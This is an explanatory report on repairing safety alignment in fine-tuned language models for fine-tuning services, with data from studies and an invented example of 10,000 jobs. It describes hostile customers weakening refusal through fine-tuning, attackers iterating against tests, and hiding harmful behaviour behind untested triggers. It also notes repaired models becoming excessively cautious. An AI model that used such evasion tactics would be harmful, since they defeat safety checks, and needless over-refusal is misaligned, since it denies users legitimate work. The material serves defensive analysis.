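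## Why repairs suit companies that run fine-tuning as a service

Repairs suit companies that run fine-tuning as a service mostly because the repairs don't need much durability there. A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer, repairs it and serves it from its own machines can make sure that nobody changes the model afterwards. In terms of durability, D(*c*, *k*), the number of later training steps *k* stays at zero, so users get the refusal rate that the model has right after the repair.

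### The setting in the Antidote paper

Huang and colleagues give the standard description of this setting in their paper on Antidote, the repair that deletes weights. A customer uploads data, some of it harmful, and the company fine-tunes its aligned model on it, repairs the result and serves it without releasing the weights. The company also keeps two datasets. It uses harmful requests with safe answers (5,000 examples in the experiments) for the original alignment. To find the weights to delete, it uses harmful requests with harmful answers (2,000 examples).

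Huang and colleagues argue that the company has a duty to keep the model's answers harmless, and may face lawsuits if it doesn't, because the answers come from its own servers. They cite California's SB-1047 as a law already in force, but the governor vetoed it. Even without such a law, few companies would want to serve harmful answers under their own name.

A company that runs fine-tuning as a service can't predict how much data a customer will upload. When Huang and colleagues increased the upload from 100 to 5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful, the harmful score without a repair rose from 65.5 to 79.4. With the Antidote repair, it rose from 57.0 to 64.6. Antidote nearly halved the increase, but the repaired models still gave harmful answers more than half the time, so a company's control over the fine-tuning process can't make up for a weak repair.

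### Six conditions a service can meet

The first condition is that the company makes the last change to the model before deployment, so that no later training, harmless or hostile, can undo the repair. Damage that a customer prepared in advance can still defeat it. Lee and colleagues' informed attacker defeated their repair this way, but that attacker also controlled how the training ran. A customer who can only upload data would probably find this harder.

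The company also holds the reference checkpoints, so it can use RESTA, Safe LoRA or SPECTRA without having to find a matching copy of the aligned model. If it has never published that model, a hostile customer can't privately test whether an attack gets past the repair. But a repair that copies the reference also copies its faults, and some aligned models, such as Mistral-7B, refuse poorly to begin with.

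Keeping the weights private prevents outsiders from removing the repair, though they can still try jailbreaks. The company's own engineers may quantize the model to serve it more cheaply, so they need to check refusal in the version they serve.

Testing the repaired model catches repairs that fail for ordinary reasons, such as a customer's choice of training settings, but it misses any behaviour that the test prompts don't trigger.

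The company can repair the model again after every job, which matters because customers do continue training models that earlier jobs produced. OpenAI allows this, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. A fresh repair keeps the newly weakened model from reaching users, but damage can still build up, as it did when Guo, Wu and Yiu reapplied Safe LoRA after every task. A company could avoid this by returning to the original aligned model each time and training it on all of the customer's data so far.

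Finally, the company can watch how people use the model. If it notices harmful answers that its tests missed, it can withdraw the model at once, though it can't undo any harm those answers have already caused.

### Who can apply each kind of repair

Developers outside a service also meet some of these conditions, so whether they can use a repair depends on what it requires. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library that implements dozens of defences and sorts them into four families. Three of the families work on a finished model. The fourth, constrained fine-tuning, repeats the customer's training with safeguards added, so it is a defence during fine-tuning and not a repair.

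| Family | What the user must supply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the weights by formula | The fine-tuned model and two reference checkpoints | A repaired model in seconds |
| Unlearning | The fine-tuned model, examples to forget and examples to keep | A repaired model after more training |
| Steering | A running model and settings calibrated on contrasting prompts | A wrapper that adjusts the model as it answers |
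| Constrained fine-tuning | The starting model and the fine-tuning data | A new model after hours of training |

A fine-tuning service can supply everything in the second column. Its customer has the training data but can't edit the model, or even steer it, because steering changes activations inside the running model. The customer can filter requests and answers but otherwise depends on the company.

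Seth and colleagues compared three of the families on Llama models that had lost different amounts of refusal. The figures are average refusal rates on seven sets of harmful requests, for one method from each family.

| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Formula | Unlearning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
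| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 82.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 98.6% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 99.1% | 89.0% |

The formula worked best after mild damage and fell short of the original model after severe damage. This suits a company that can switch to a slower method when the quick one isn't enough, as Seth and colleagues recommend. But part of the improvement may be excessive caution, because several of the models refused far more than the original and this comparison doesn't include over-refusal. Each result also comes from a single run.

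The damage fine-tuning did to refusal varied so much between models that a company would have to measure it for every job. Training on code cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 64.5 points and Qwen3-4B's by 0.3.

### What the services do now

OpenAI and Microsoft already test models after fine-tuning. OpenAI checks each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories the model failed, so that the customer can plan further training.

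Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the newest models customers could fine-tune, describes two checks. Microsoft first scans the data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the model. If the model gives harmful answers too often, the customer can't deploy it and has to review the data and submit the job again.

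Neither company describes repairing a model that fails. Both could do so, since they hold the weights and make the final decision about release, but they leave the problem with the customer. Repeating the full safety alignment after every job may cost too much, but repairs by formula take little computing time. In one of Seth and colleagues' case studies, three such repairs took between 2.9 and 16.6 seconds on a model with 3 billion parameters. The best of the three took 4.3 seconds, so 10,000 repairs at that speed would take about 12 hours. Testing the repaired models would probably take much longer.

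A service that repaired fine-tuned models would also have to repair the intermediate copies that customers can use. OpenAI saves a usable checkpoint after each of the last three passes through the data, and a customer could choose one of those instead of the final model. Microsoft lets customers pause a job and deploy the partly trained model, but only after a safety evaluation.

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues attacked in 2023. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and in July it cut off existing customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with every model that customers have fine-tuned from them.

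Microsoft is keeping its fine-tuning service open for longer. Under the schedule it had published by June 2026, existing customers can train GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the resulting models until October 2027. New customers had to start before the original models retired in October 2026. According to a post on Microsoft's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), hundreds of customers use fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Microsoft has also added open-weight models such as Qwen3 32B to the service. Its *AI on Azure 101*, whose product details a Microsoft employee checked on 29 October 2026, still presents fine-tuning as an option.

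When OpenAI announced in May that it was withdrawing from fine-tuning, companies could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, according to Tessl, which sells tools for AI coding.

### A worked example with 10,000 jobs

An invented example shows what a repair would add to the current policy of testing and blocking. Suppose a service runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs. In 200 of them (2%), the customer's data contains harmful examples by accident. Another 10 (0.1%) come from hostile customers. Suppose also, for now, that all 210 of these jobs produce an unsafe model and the other 9,790 do not.

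The repair works on 95% of the accidental cases but only 30% of the hostile ones. The test catches 90% of the models that are unsafe because of an accident and 40% of those that are unsafe by design. For each group,

unsafe models released = jobs × (1 − repair success rate) × (1 − share the test catches)

The accidental jobs give 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, and the hostile ones give 10 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 4.2. The table compares this policy with simpler ones.

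| Policy | Unsafe by accident | Unsafe by design | Total released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair and no test | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Test only | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Repair only | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Repair, then test | 1 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Adding the repair to the test cuts the number of unsafe models released from 26 to about 5. It also cuts the number of customers who meant no harm but are blocked from 180 to 9. Each blocked customer has to find the bad examples and start again.

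The repair is much less effective against hostile customers, who account for 5% of the unsafe models at the start but about 80% of those released. The estimate of 4.2 may be too low, because the calculation assumes that a model that survives the repair is no harder to catch than any other. If an attacker made the harmful behaviour appear only under an untested condition, that could defeat both the repair and the test, and all seven models would get through.

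The test's 40% catch rate is a guess. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* reports that its AI agents caught 56.2% of hostile fine-tunes while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. At those rates, the service would release 3.1 hostile models instead of 4.2, but it would also block about 100 of the 9,983 safe models, far more than the unsafe ones it would catch. Lowering the false-alarm rate may therefore matter as much to the company as catching more attackers.

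Harmless data often weakens refusal, so the assumption that it does no damage is too generous. If a tenth of the 9,790 harmless jobs also produced unsafe models, the company would have 979 more to handle. Suppose the repair and the test worked as well on these as on the accidental cases. With testing alone, the company would release about 98 of them and block 881 customers who had done nothing wrong. Adding the repair would reduce these numbers to about 5 and 44. Most of a repair's value to a service probably comes from fixing models for ordinary customers like these.

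### Customers who keep trying

A hostile customer can submit many jobs and learn from the results. In the example, each hostile job has a 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% chance of producing an unsafe model that passes the test. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.42)⁵ ≈ 93%

A customer who learned from each failure would do even better. The services' current rules make this somewhat easier, because both companies name the categories that a model failed, and Microsoft doesn't charge for training a model it then refuses to deploy. But honest customers also need to know the failed categories so they can fix their data.

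A company's best defense against repeated attempts is that it sees every one. Suppose it closes an account the first time the test flags a model as unsafe. Each hostile job then has a 42% chance of succeeding, a 28% chance of being caught, and a 30% chance that the repair works and the customer tries again. Even with unlimited attempts, the customer's chance of ever succeeding is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 60%. That is still high, and the rule would also close the accounts of the 9 innocent customers whose models failed and the 100 or so whose models were wrongly flagged. A company could instead have a person review the account after the first failure.

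Monitoring gives the company another chance to catch misuse after release. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such a system for GPT-5. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, warns an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk ones, and cuts off its access if they continue, usually after seven days. OpenAI may also block individual users whose biology or chemistry requests look suspicious. A company could monitor fine-tuned models in the same way. A customer who has evaded both the repair and the test would then have to use the unsafe model sparingly, although a single answer obtained within the seven days could still do serious harm.

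Stanford HAI, a research institute, warned that offering fine-tuning brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one, even though customers never get access to the weights. A company can preserve some of the difference in risk through monitoring and limits on accounts.

### Services that give customers control of the weights

Some services give customers the weights. These customers can then do anything the holder of an open-weight model can do, including removing the repair, and the company can no longer test or withdraw the model.

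When a customer fine-tunes a model for one of Microsoft's pay-per-use deployments, the model stays on Microsoft's machines and the customer can't download it. Microsoft gives companies more freedom with its newer MAI models. Dobler (2026), in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, reports that companies can license and adapt the weights but may run them only in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft AI is offering these licences first to companies it works with directly.

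Under such a licence the customer may make the last change to the model, so a repair that Microsoft applied beforehand would have to survive the customer's later changes. Because the model stays in Azure, Microsoft could still require a test before the customer puts it into use, although the licence alone doesn't guarantee one.

Baseten, which hosts models for others, offers fine-tuning of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. It advertises that the customer controls the fine-tuned model and that Microsoft can't see what the customer builds. Microsoft therefore can't repair or monitor these models. Baseten runs them, so it is better placed to do both, provided that its promise of customer control allows repairs the customer didn't ask for.

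The objection therefore holds for weights that customers download. A company can reduce the problem by releasing only repaired weights, which protects honest customers until they next train the model. To stop a hostile customer from removing the repair, the company would have to refuse to release the weights at all.

### Accuracy and legitimate changes to refusal

Customers pay for accuracy on their own task, and some repairs reduce it. A service can measure the loss by holding back part of the customer's data for testing. In Seth and colleagues' medical case study, fine-tuning on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors cut a Llama-3.2-3B model's refusal rate from 87.0% to 57.5% on one set of harmful requests. The SafeMERGE repair raised the refusal rate to 72.0% and the score on medical exam questions from 50.6% to 53.1%. But another repair, applied at full strength without adjustment,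 left the model with a refusal rate of 13.5% and a medical score of 20.7%. A company that used one setting for every job could seriously damage some customers' models.

A company could also limit the loss of accuracy by repairing only the models that fail its test. In the invented example, it would repair 184 unsafe models and about 98 that the test wrongly flagged, instead of all 10,000. However, the 26 unsafe models that pass the test would be released unrepaired, compared with about 5 under the stricter policy. Either policy could be reasonable, depending on how much the repair reduces accuracy.

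Some customers have good reasons to want the model to refuse less. A security company may need help analysing malware, and a team of content moderators may need examples of hate speech explained. A repair that restores every refusal would undo what they paid for. Fixed rules can already interfere with ordinary work, and Microsoft doesn't let customers change its thresholds. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe even though one of OpenAI's own moderation models had flagged none of the entries. One customer's account doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

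The company could agree on exceptions with customers whose identity and business it has checked, and repair refusal for everything else. SLDR and HyperSafe assess each request separately, so the company could exclude malware analysis from the requests they treat as harmful. SPECTRA would probably be less selective, because the refusal directions for different topics have much the same effect. Hostile customers could also apply for exceptions, so the company would need to monitor the models with exceptions more closely than the rest.

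### Passing a test that misses the problem

Seth and colleagues' other case study shows how narrow a safety test can be. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. Its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell by only four points, a drop small enough to pass many safety tests. They then gave it prompts that encouraged discriminatory lending, and counted how often it refused and how often it justified a decision by a protected characteristic, such as the applicant's sex or religion.

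| Stage | General harmful requests refused | Unfair lending requests refused | Answers citing a protected characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| After repair | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| After repair and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% |

The repaired model was safer than the original on general requests, but much worse at refusing unfair ones, which is what a lender most needs to get right. Steering brought refusals of unfair requests back to their original level, but that level was very low, so no repair that aims to restore the aligned model's behaviour would have been enough here.

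Even tests of general refusal can give different results for the same model. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical data and found that it refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. A service that tested only on HarmBench might have released the model without repairing it.

A company can add tests from each customer's field, which a lender or a hospital could help write. It can also correct its mistakes later, because it still holds the weights. Whenever it improves its tests, it should run them on the models customers are already using. But changing a test can also cause problems. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset had passed OpenAI's checks once and later failed with identical settings. The reply was that OpenAI had released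 an update to prevent this from recurring.

### Firms that host their own models

A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, like the hospital with its discharge letters, meets nearly all the same conditions as a fine-tuning service. Seth and colleagues think whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage.

The firm is better off in one respect, because it has no hostile customers uploading data. This mostly removes the group that repairs handle worst in the invented example. The firm could still train on a public dataset that someone has tampered with, and because the original model is public, that person could have tried the repair beforehand.

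A firm that fine-tunes a single model for itself is more likely than a fine-tuning service to lack the skills to test a repair. It is also more likely to lack the motive, because nobody outside the firm would notice if it skipped the test. A large service can spread the cost of building tests over thousands of jobs, while the firm has to build them for one model. A shared library such as SafeTune makes this easier, but SafeTune's free licence covers research, evaluation and audits and forbids commercial exploitation, so the firm may need to pay for a separate licence.

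Repairs therefore suit more than just companies that fine-tune models for customers. They suit anyone who wants the model to refuse and has final control over its weights. That includes many firms that host open-weight models, and there may soon be more of them as OpenAI's former customers look for alternatives. Firms that retrain every few months will need to repair the model each time, and Seth and colleagues list as an open question whether repairs remain stable over repeated rounds of fine-tuning.
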